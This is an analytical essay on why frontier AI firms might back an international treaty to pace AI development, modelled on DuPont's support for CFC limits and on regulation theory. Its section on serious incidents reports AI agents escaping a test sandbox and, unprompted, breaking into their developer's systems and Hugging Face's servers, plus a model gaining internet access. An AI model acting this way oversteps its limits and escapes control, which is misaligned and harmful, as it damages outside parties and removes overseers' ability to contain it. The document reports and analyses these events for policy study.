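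Most plausibly, the ozone hole made American regulation likely, DuPont preferred a treaty to American regulation alone, and CFC substitutes made a treaty bearable and perhaps lucrative. Company culture probably also helped. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman in 1974, had taught DuPont to bargain over environmental laws, and in 1980 the company broke with the rest of the chemical industry to support a law making companies pay to clean up toxic waste. Much of the evidence about DuPont's motives comes from its own officials, who had good reason to present the decision favorably, so how much each factor mattered is guesswork.

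### Conditions that held in 1986

One case cannot show which of these conditions were necessary for DuPont's support. The evidence is strongest for the fifth and sixth, because DuPont acted on both.

1. **A leading position in a concentrated industry.** DuPont had about half the US market and a quarter of the world's, and there were fewer than half a dozen major producers.
2. **Little to lose.** CFCs made up about 2% of company sales, and overcapacity had kept their real price flat for a decade.
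3. **A more profitable replacement within reach.** It was about five years away, and only a legal limit on CFCs could create a market for it.
4. **A visible shock, confirmed in-house.** The ozone hole had alarmed the public, and DuPont's own scientists concluded that growth in CFCs was unsafe.
5. **The threat of a stricter domestic rule.** Company officials thought that one was inevitable if the industry did nothing.
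6. **A rule that would also bind foreign rivals.** The aerosol ban had shown what it cost to be regulated alone, and the treaty's trade restrictions made it hard for competitors to stay outside.
7. **A mild first step.** DuPont asked for a cap and accepted a 50% cut over about ten years, which gave producers and their customers time to adapt.
8. **Output that was easy to count.** CFCs came from a small number of chemical plants, and producers already reported their totals through a trade association.
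9. **Managers used to bargaining with regulators.** DuPont had helped to shape environmental laws before, even when the rest of its industry objected.

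## When a firm gains from a binding international rule

DuPont preferred a treaty to the American law it expected to face otherwise. A frontier AI firm can make the same comparison. It favors a binding international rule if it expects to be worth more with the rule than without it. Writing that difference as a sum makes it easier to see what would have to change for the firm to favor the rule.

### The terms of the choice

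Call the difference Δ (delta). The firm favors the rule if Δ is above zero.

Δ = −C − G + qD + L + vR + M

Here q and v are probabilities between 0 and 1. The other letters are amounts of money over the same period, say ten years.

- C is the cost of complying, such as audits, tests, security and the staff who deal with inspectors.
- G is the growth the firm forgoes by building or releasing models later, less whatever it saves on training them. It assumes that the firm slows down alone, so it includes customers who leave for rivals.
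- D is the cost of the domestic rules that the treaty would replace, and q is the probability that the firm would otherwise face them.
- L is the fall in the firm's expected losses from incidents and lawsuits.
- R is what the firm gains if its rivals obey the same rule, including the customers it gets back. The probability that verification works, so that rivals really do obey, is v.
- M is the profit from any market the rule creates, as the limits on CFCs did for substitutes.

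D includes only the rules that the treaty would displace, so it is zero if a country keeps its own law and adds the treaty. But if that law already requires the same audits as the treaty, C is also close to zero, because the firm is already paying for them. The treaty then costs the firm little and may bind its foreign rivals.

In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the model's terms, he expects vR to cancel most of G. That requires a high v, but according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July employees' statement, the necessary tools did not exist yet. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

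Δ also depends on which rule is proposed. Shared testing standards add a little to C and almost nothing to G, so a firm can sincerely want them (level 2) while opposing a treaty with inspectors (level 4).

### A worked example

These are invented round numbers, in billions of dollars, for a firm considering a treaty that would slow it down.

| Term | Domestic law unlikely | Domestic law likely | Domestic law likely, verification weak |
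|---|---|---|---|
| −C | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| −G | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| qD | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 |
| L | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| vR | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Δ** | **−10** | **+8** | **−7** |

The firm initially opposes the treaty. When its home government gets serious about regulation and q rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the firm supports the same treaty. If it then learns that verification is only half as likely to work as it had thought, it opposes the treaty again.

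The break-even value of v is probably more useful than the totals. This firm needs v to be above 0.8 to support the treaty when domestic law is unlikely, but only above 0.44 when it is likely. So a firm that fears regulation at home can accept weaker verification abroad. This may partly explain why DuPont could endorse treaty limits without mentioning verification, although CFC output was also easy to count.

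The five triggers move different terms:

- A serious incident raises L, because the firm now expects accidents to cost it more. It probably raises q as well, since voters will want a law.
- Losing a lead usually raises R, because a firm that has fallen behind gains more from holding the leader back.
- Falling margins lower G. Growth that would have earned little is cheap to give up.
- Greater liability raises L, provided that obeying the rule makes the firm less likely to cause harm or to lose in court.
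- Fragmented national rules raise D if one treaty could replace several laws, and q rises as more governments legislate.

None of the five directly raises v, which depends on what inspectors can measure and whether governments let them in. They don't supply M either. DuPont had substitutes to sell, but it is hard to name a product that only an AI treaty would make profitable, except perhaps models with an official safety certificate.

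### Raising rivals' costs

The idea behind R is that a rule can cost a firm money and still leave it richer, if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out a small one. The large firm sells more, so it loses money faster than its victim, and the later profits may never come. A firm that raises its rival's costs can profit without driving the rival out, because the rival cuts production and the firm can immediately raise its price or take more of the market. Their example was a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the dominant firm.

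Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Each small firm produces until its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, equals the market price. The dominant firm serves whatever demand is left. Suppose a rule adds A to the dominant firm's average cost per unit and F to the fringe's marginal cost. The fringe produces less, so the price rises by some fraction of F. If that rise is larger than A, the dominant firm gains even if it sells no more than before. For small changes, this happens when

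A < F ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f))

where s is the dominant firm's market share, e is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and f is the percentage by which the fringe increases its output for the same price rise. With s at one half and both e and f at 1, the right-hand side is F/3. The rule then pays if it costs the dominant firm less than a third as much per unit as it costs the fringe. If buyers hardly react to price, nearly all of F ends up in the price and the strategy works well. If they would stop buying at the slightest increase, it doesn't work at all.

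Critics of the AI firms make a version of this argument. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own benefit. He said the plan would impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" and startups can't, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic drugs.

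The theory supports Sacks less than it seems to. A fixed cost is the same however much a firm sells, so it does not change the marginal cost in the formula above. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory has focused on variable costs. A fixed cost helps a large firm mainly by pushing small competitors out or discouraging new ones, which Salop and Scheffman also allow for. Whether that happens depends on whom the rule covers. Amodei's June proposal and Lehane's September one would spare most small developers, so the rivals bearing the cost would mainly be other large firms. Sacks has a stronger case if the rules cover small customized models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about those, especially ones anyone can download and alter.

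The argument about capture also largely leaves out foreign competitors. An American law on its own raises costs for American firms but not for their foreign rivals, as DuPont had learned from the aerosol ban. A firm can get R from a foreign rival only if the rival's government imposes the rule too.

Salop and Scheffman also show that a cost that falls equally on every firm can raise the whole industry's profits if high barriers keep new competitors out, marginal costs rise by more than average costs, and buyers are not very sensitive to price. A handful of frontier firms could in theory all profit from a pacing rule that burdened all of them. But it is far from obvious that AI customers are that insensitive to price.

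### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants a rule because it would profit from it needs a better argument to make in public. The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 where such arguments come from. He had joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them.

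In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them too because their legal competitors have to close. The law passes because both groups want it, and regulators like it because it is simple to administer. His oldest example is the London weavers, who obtained a clause in the Magna Carta requiring all cloth to match the London dimensions. This legally binding technical standard presumably cost the London weavers very little.

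In the AI version, safety researchers and worried members of the public are the Baptists, and the firms with the best models are the bootleggers. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, thought the two companies were trying to win public favor and set the terms of their own oversight before going public. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

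The Baptists may still be right that alcohol is harmful, and AI may be harmful too. The theory is more useful as a warning about the details of a rule, where the interested party pursues its advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that companies calling for regulation can "convert public fears into private moats". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this need not involve corruption, since regulated firms often influence rules in subtle ways.

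The moral argument also has to suit whoever is in power. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) tests Yandle's theory against experience in several US administrations and finds that the winning arguments vary greatly between them. This may be partly why Altman proposed a "US-led" forum.

### Who gains and who pays

In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) studied environmental cases and found that whether a rule kept the support of the companies it bound or faced constant attack depended mostly on how it distributed costs and benefits.

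In Stiglerian situations, the regulated firms benefit from a rule and its costs are spread thinly over everyone else, so the firms lobby for the rule and it tends to last. These situations are named after the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, as Carrigan and Coglianese recount in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In Olsonian situations, named after the economist Mancur Olson, a few firms bear the costs while the benefits are spread over the public. The firms fight the rule hard, the public barely notices what it stands to gain, and the rule is unstable.

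Oye and Maxwell proposed compensating the losers in Olsonian situations. An earlier version of their paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (1993), called this "buying off powerful potential losers" and called the Stiglerian route "cartelization by regulation". Oye and Maxwell were still moderately optimistic, because a selfish campaign for profits or subsidies can end up protecting the environment.

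CFC regulation was close to the case Stigler described, because a few producers stood to gain and many users shared the cost. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that climate policy would be much harder because its costs would be concentrated and its benefits dispersed.

AI rules could be of either kind. Shared testing standards look Stiglerian, since the leading firms already run such tests and can pass the cost on to many customers. A limit on the pace of development looks Olsonian, since a few firms and their investors would give up growth for everyone's safety. Firms should therefore be more willing to ask for standards than for limits. OpenAI's requests for most of 2026 fit this prediction, but Anthropic's support for legal speed limits does not. Neither does Altman and Brockman's argument on 30 November for shared limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip humans, with laboratories proving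 their safeguards before each new threshold (VandeHei and Allen). Either the firms expect a large R from limits that bind everyone, which would fit the model, or they want something besides money.

Governments that wanted a pacing treaty could also try compensating firms, for example with public contracts or easier access to electricity, which would add to M in the model. Governments would not have to win over every firm at once. Maxwell and Briscoe concluded from the CFC case that companies in the same industry often stand to gain different amounts from a rule, which makes room for coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

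### Conviction, employees and fear

The main objection to the model is that an executive who fears dying in an AI catastrophe has a reason to want a treaty, whatever its effect on the share price. Many of the people who run these companies say they are frightened. Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

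Employees also have leverage, because companies compete fiercely to hire them. Amodei wrote in November that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join. He says that after a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

The best evidence of conviction is support for a rule that makes the firm worse off. Amodei's position on state laws and lawsuits comes close. A firm that cared only about profit would want a federal law to override state laws and compliance to protect it in court. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not shield AI companies from liability. In the model, this means giving up much of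 D and part of L. This evidence is not conclusive, since a firm that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may be happy to see careless firms sued.

Some evidence points the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. He also says that Anthropic's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If so, G would be very large. He concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't.

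It is easy enough to add these motives to the model:

Δ′ = Δ + vH + E

H is the money the firm's leaders would give up to avoid the harm a working treaty would prevent, including harm to themselves. It must be multiplied by v because a treaty that rivals ignore prevents little harm. E is what the firm saves by keeping employees who would leave if it opposed the treaty.

Suppose H is 20 in the worked example and E is zero. With domestic law unlikely, Δ′ is −10 + 12, or +2, so the firm supports the treaty without any trigger. With domestic law likely but verification weak, Δ′ is −7 + 6, or −1, and the firm still does not support it. Even executives with strong convictions should care a lot about verification, so Amodei's emphasis on it doesn't show whether he is acting from conviction or self-interest.

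Adding H makes the model predict much less. Nobody outside a firm can measure H, so an observer can explain any support or refusal by assuming a large or small value. The model no longer predicts whether or when a firm will support a given treaty. It also can't rule out a change of position with no visible cause, because H may have changed. The summer incident that helped change Amodei's mind could have raised H, but it would also have raised L and q. The model now predicts only that each trigger should make support more likely than before.

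While no treaty is in prospect, public statements are weak evidence of either motive, as was the CFC producers' appeal of 1980. Speaking up does carry some risk for Anthropic, which warned in its IPO filing of "political backlash" over its views on safety (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). But it can also win employees, customers and goodwill. If governments draft a treaty that would burden one of these firms more than its rivals, that firm's response will be better evidence.

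## Serious incidents and signs of losing control

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down AI development: OpenAI's models had attacked another company during a test that summer, and AI had begun to speed up AI research. The public heard about the attack within days, but the speed-up appeared first in the firms' internal data, and most of the best evidence for it is still secret.

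After a public accident frightens voters, their representatives may pass a law. Evidence inside a firm also frightens its leaders, often before outsiders can judge whether the fear is justified. DuPont had both kinds of shock before it asked for a treaty, first from the ozone hole and then from its own scientists' findings.

### How an event changes a firm's interests

In the model above, an accident can raise both q, the chance of a domestic law, and L, what the treaty saves the firm in accidents and lawsuits. But public alarm does a firm little harm until legislators respond to it, and L rises only if the treaty would make such accidents less likely.

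In the worked example, the firm starts at −10 when domestic law is unlikely. Suppose an accident raises q from 0.2 to 0.4, which adds 6, and L from 4 to 9, which adds 5. The total becomes +1 and the firm supports the treaty, although neither change alone would have been enough.

A firm can also suffer from an accident it had no part in. Most customers and legislators can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, so a disaster at one company may lead to boycotts and strict laws that affect them all. This gives the careful firm a reason to want its rivals held to a standard, although it would be easier to tell everyone that it is different.

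Finally, an event can convince a firm's leaders that the danger is greater than they thought, which raises H, the money they would give up to avoid it. They also have to believe that extra time would help. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

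These motives lead firms to favor different rules. A firm that worries about careless rivals at home may be satisfied with an American law or an industry body. It needs rules that also bind foreign developers only if it fears an accident abroad or would lose too much business by slowing down when they don't.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had tried to cut them off from the internet but was running them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models got out, and over several days AI agents working together broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do this. An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident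 and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Amodei agreed that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. But he worried that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and he thought such agents could exist within 6 to 12 months.

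Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. One of its teams had noticed some of the same behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.

OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier weeks, when the company missed the warning signs.

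People in the industry drew different lessons from the incident. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took it as proof that no single company working in secret could solve AI safety, and he wanted defenders everywhere to have broad access to AI (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). His position is in tension with a treaty that restricts the technology.

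Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies pressed OpenAI for details within days. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a training pause like OpenAI's. But by September, Amodei was writing that similar, though less severe, incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it.

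Governments did less. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and a White House accord encouraged companies to let in outside evaluators. In early November, the administration was still encouraging AI companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). OpenAI wanted more legal regulation than that. Lehane proposed that companies be required to give prompt written notice to anyone whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing, which closely matches what happened in the July attack.

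It is hard to say how much the incident changed the firms' positions. Amodei names it as one of his two reasons, but Lehane attributed OpenAI's new support for some California bills to "the recent jump in capabilities". OpenAI had also proposed a global forum in May, before the attack. The incident is a better explanation for the later shift from standards to pace.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

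Amodei's other reason was recursive self-improvement, which he said was starting to happen across the industry and had made AI advance "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Lehane used the term more narrowly, and the two men disagree more about its meaning than about the facts. He wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop one generation after another without people, "is not happening today", though AI was already accelerating parts of the research.

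METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tested the claim at Anthropic. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Over 11 weeks, from August to October, it examined internal test results, computing budgets, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In the past year, the company had made as much progress on benchmarks as in the two years to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next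 year.

The "twice as fast" estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The speed-up may also apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, since METR had much less evidence about messier work. Anthropic's past progress may also have been faster than it appeared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

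Still, METR's researchers saw the hidden evidence and became more worried than the published numbers alone would justify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he grants that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

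Anthropic's safety policy had already set a threshold for alarmingly fast research. It is met when the company observes or expects AI assistance to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the earlier rate. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A document about its newest model, dated the day before, had stated that the model did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because one judgment concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole.

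Anthropic may have crossed the threshold earlier. In August it had reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report and thought it "plausible" that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean toward thinking it had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The threshold is an early warning, and crossing it does not mean that anyone has lost control of an AI system.

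This kind of evidence can make a firm more or less likely to support a treaty. If AI speeds up a company's research, its leaders have more to fear from continuing, so H rises. They also have more to lose by stopping, because each month of research is worth more, so G rises. R rises as well, because they gain more if a treaty stops a rival from using the same advantage. In the worked example, suppose G and R both rise by 20. With v at 0.6, the rise in G lowers support for the treaty by 20 and the rise in R adds only 12, so support falls by 8. H would have to rise by more than 13 to offset that.

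The discovery that most alarms a firm's leaders may also make a weakly verified treaty less attractive to them. Anthropic's policy reflects this problem. It separates what the company will do alone from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

In a comment published with the July employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that pacing works "only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse.

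METR's study was also a small trial of verification, and it showed that outsiders can learn a lot about a company's rate of progress if the company lets them in. But METR needed 11 weeks at a cooperative firm to produce an estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and that range is too wide for an inspector to enforce a limit on the pace of progress. A required wait before a company uses a new model for research is probably easier to check, since the inspector only has to establish whether people or programs are using the model.

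### What the firms gave up

Both companies then accepted some real costs, although no law required it.

OpenAI isolated the model behind the July attack and moved staff to security and safety work. In August it disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported, and at the end of that month its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. From 20 September to 1 October, it also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Altman addressed the UN Security Council three days into that second pause.

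Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to work on the next one.

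Anthropic's delay is the better evidence of conviction, because Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused it. A company whose models have just broken into its own systems would probably stop to fix them whatever it believed about the future of AI. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

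The delay helps everyone else much less. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, and other companies have not promised to wait.

The waiting period does somewhat better. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. Waits apply to every new model, so their effects add up, whereas Anthropic has delayed pretraining once. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so neither wait would cause a delay close to the year or two that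 Amodei wants.

Critics responded harshly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50 km/h. After the November essay, he raised the second speed to 85 km/h.

Both sides can be right about the six weeks. A firm that slows down alone bears most of the commercial cost and gives the world very little extra time, which is a good argument for a rule that binds everyone. Whether that rule has to be international depends on how long the safety work will take. Amodei seems to think that the right choices could make the risks very small, and in November he said little about international coordination. Lifland thinks that making the risks very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American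 lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. A chief executive who thinks the problem needs a year or two can stop at level 3, but one who came to share Lifland's estimate would have a strong reason to go to level 4.

### What earlier accidents led to

Accidents in other industries have led to self-regulation more readily than to treaties.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and killed no one, but frightened the public. By the end of that year, American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and grades them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because every company understood that another accident anywhere could shut down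 the whole industry. A strong federal regulator backed the institute and could close a plant that ignored it.

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The American chemical industry's main response was Responsible Care, a code of conduct that Canadian producers had developed and that the American trade association adopted in 1988. At first the code had no outside inspections or real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found no sign that members were improving faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that they were improving more slowly.

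Congress also responded to Bhopal with a 1986 law that made American companies report their toxic releases. A treaty on preventing major industrial accidents followed only in 1993, and few countries have ratified it. Bhopal was by far the deadliest of these accidents, so the death toll does not explain which accidents lead to treaties.

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties at the IAEA. One requires states to quickly notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and it came into force that October. The other sets out how states will help each other after an accident.

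### Why Chernobyl produced treaties so quickly

Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and the Soviet government had warned nobody. Other countries learned of the accident after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Each neighboring government could see that its own laws gave it no protection from a foreign reactor, which was not an obvious lesson of Three Mile Island or Bhopal.

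The treaties also placed few demands on governments. A duty to report accidents requires nothing of a state until it has one, and neither treaty set rules for building or running a reactor. Governments did not conclude a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, without inspectors or penalties.

Diplomats were able to write treaties within months because the IAEA had already drawn up voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in the years after Three Mile Island. The Soviet Union also cooperated. Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international early-warning system less than three weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, when his government badly needed to repair its reputation.

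We can learn little from Chernobyl about how a private firm would behave, because a state owned the reactor and states negotiated the treaties. The nuclear industry also responded as it usually does, by founding a worldwide association of operators in 1989 to review plants. A company might end up bound by a treaty it opposed if the accident were bad enough.

The July 2026 attack looks more like Three Mile Island. It did little damage and alarmed people mainly because of what might have happened. The firms responded much as one would expect, by bringing in outside evaluators, proposing industry standards and supporting domestic law. The hotline with China serves some of the same purposes as the notification treaty, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to use it.

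If an AI accident led to a treaty soon, it would probably be a narrow one on incident reporting. Altman has already asked for common systems for reporting incidents, and such a treaty would add little to C and almost nothing to G. A firm could support a binding duty to report incidents without being any closer to accepting limits on its research. A stronger treaty would probably require an accident that did serious harm in several countries, and even then governments might find it easier to agree on notification than on the pace of AI development.

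### The ozone hole and DuPont's own assessment

The ozone hole is a closer match than any of these accidents because it mattered without anyone having to die. The hole was visible and unexpected, and although its cause was still uncertain, it led people to take an old theory seriously. The July attack did something similar for the theory that AI systems might escape human control.

DuPont's scientists then did their own assessment, as METR and Anthropic did in 2026. DuPont's methods resembled published ones, so scientists elsewhere could check its conclusion. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the most important evidence about recursive self-improvement, so governments and rivals have to decide how far to trust a company with a commercial interest in the answer and an evaluator that may not publish what it saw.

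The findings also meant different things for the two businesses. DuPont learned that growth in a product worth 2% of its revenue was unsafe. Anthropic learned that using AI to build better AI, which it is counting on to stay competitive, may be dangerous. This difference helps explain why DuPont could ask for a cap on its product, while Anthropic asks for a limit on the pace of AI development that applies to everyone.

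The AI firms responded faster than DuPont, at least in public statements. DuPont endorsed a treaty 16 months after the report of the ozone hole. Amodei published his plan less than eight weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, but it called for less than a treaty.

### Indicators and their present readings

These are the readings in early December 2026. The last column gives the term of the model that each indicator mainly affects.

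| Indicator | Present reading | Term |
|---|---|---|
| An incident that harms outsiders | One prominent case, in July 2026, with little damage | q, L |
| Serious harm in several countries | None so far | q, L |
| How firms treat a rival's accident | Anthropic distanced itself in August, then in September told every firm to act as if the accident were its own | L, R |
| Anthropic's rate of progress | About twice the earlier rate, but anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis | H, G, R |
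| Length of task that public models complete half the time | Up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months | H, G, R |
| A firm declares its own warning threshold met | Anthropic, on 10 November, based on expectations | H |
| Costs accepted without a law | Two pauses at OpenAI; a delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic | H |
| Official channels for reporting incidents abroad | Steps toward a US–China hotline | v, slightly |

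The figures on task length come from METR's tests of public models, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tests measure each task by how long a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. In March 2025 the best models could complete tasks that take such a person about an hour. These figures are useful because Anthropic cannot redact them, but they cover only models that companies have already released.

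A firm can also be late in reading its own indicators. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterward. A week later it amended the filing to admit that this had already happened.

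## Losing a company or national lead

When Anthropic asked the AI industry to slow down in September 2026, it was in the lead or close to it. A common theory predicts that companies will instead ask for limits once they fall behind. Most plans for pacing also depend on a national lead, which is how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones.

### What a firm's position predicts

A firm that has fallen behind should want a limit that holds the leader back. In the model, its R is high because it wins customers if the leader stops advancing, and its G is low because a second-best AI model earns less. A firm that is narrowly ahead may also want a limit if it keeps all firms in the same order. A firm far ahead gains almost nothing from binding its rivals, so its R is close to zero. It could also slow down without a treaty and lose few customers.

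Support should therefore be strongest in a close race, but leaders and followers should want different limits. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If a speed limit halves everyone's rate of progress, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's current level, so the lead lasts twice as long. If the limit is instead a ceiling, so that any model above a certain capability must pass a year of safety tests before release, the leader stops first. The follower catches up after six months, and for the next six the two firms sell equally good models. The leader then pulls ahead again, unless the follower can copy its safety work and pass at the same time.

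By this logic Anthropic should have asked for a speed limit. But *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September Amodei preferred capability "checkpoints". A model able to break out of common sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test software, would need certified alignment before release. This is a ceiling on capability, which the leading firm would reach first. Amodei's November proposal added waiting periods, which are closer to a speed limit.

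American firms share a national lead. If Chinese models catch up, each American firm gains more from a treaty that binds Chinese developers, so R rises. But Washington probably becomes less willing to slow its own companies, so q falls. The firm in the worked example stood at +8 because domestic law was likely. Raising R from 50 to 60 adds 6, but lowering q from 0.8 to 0.4 subtracts 12, so the total falls to +2. A shrinking national lead can therefore weaken a firm's support for a treaty. If China took the lead, American firms might badly want a treaty at a time when China had the least reason to sign one.

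### Where the firms stood when they spoke

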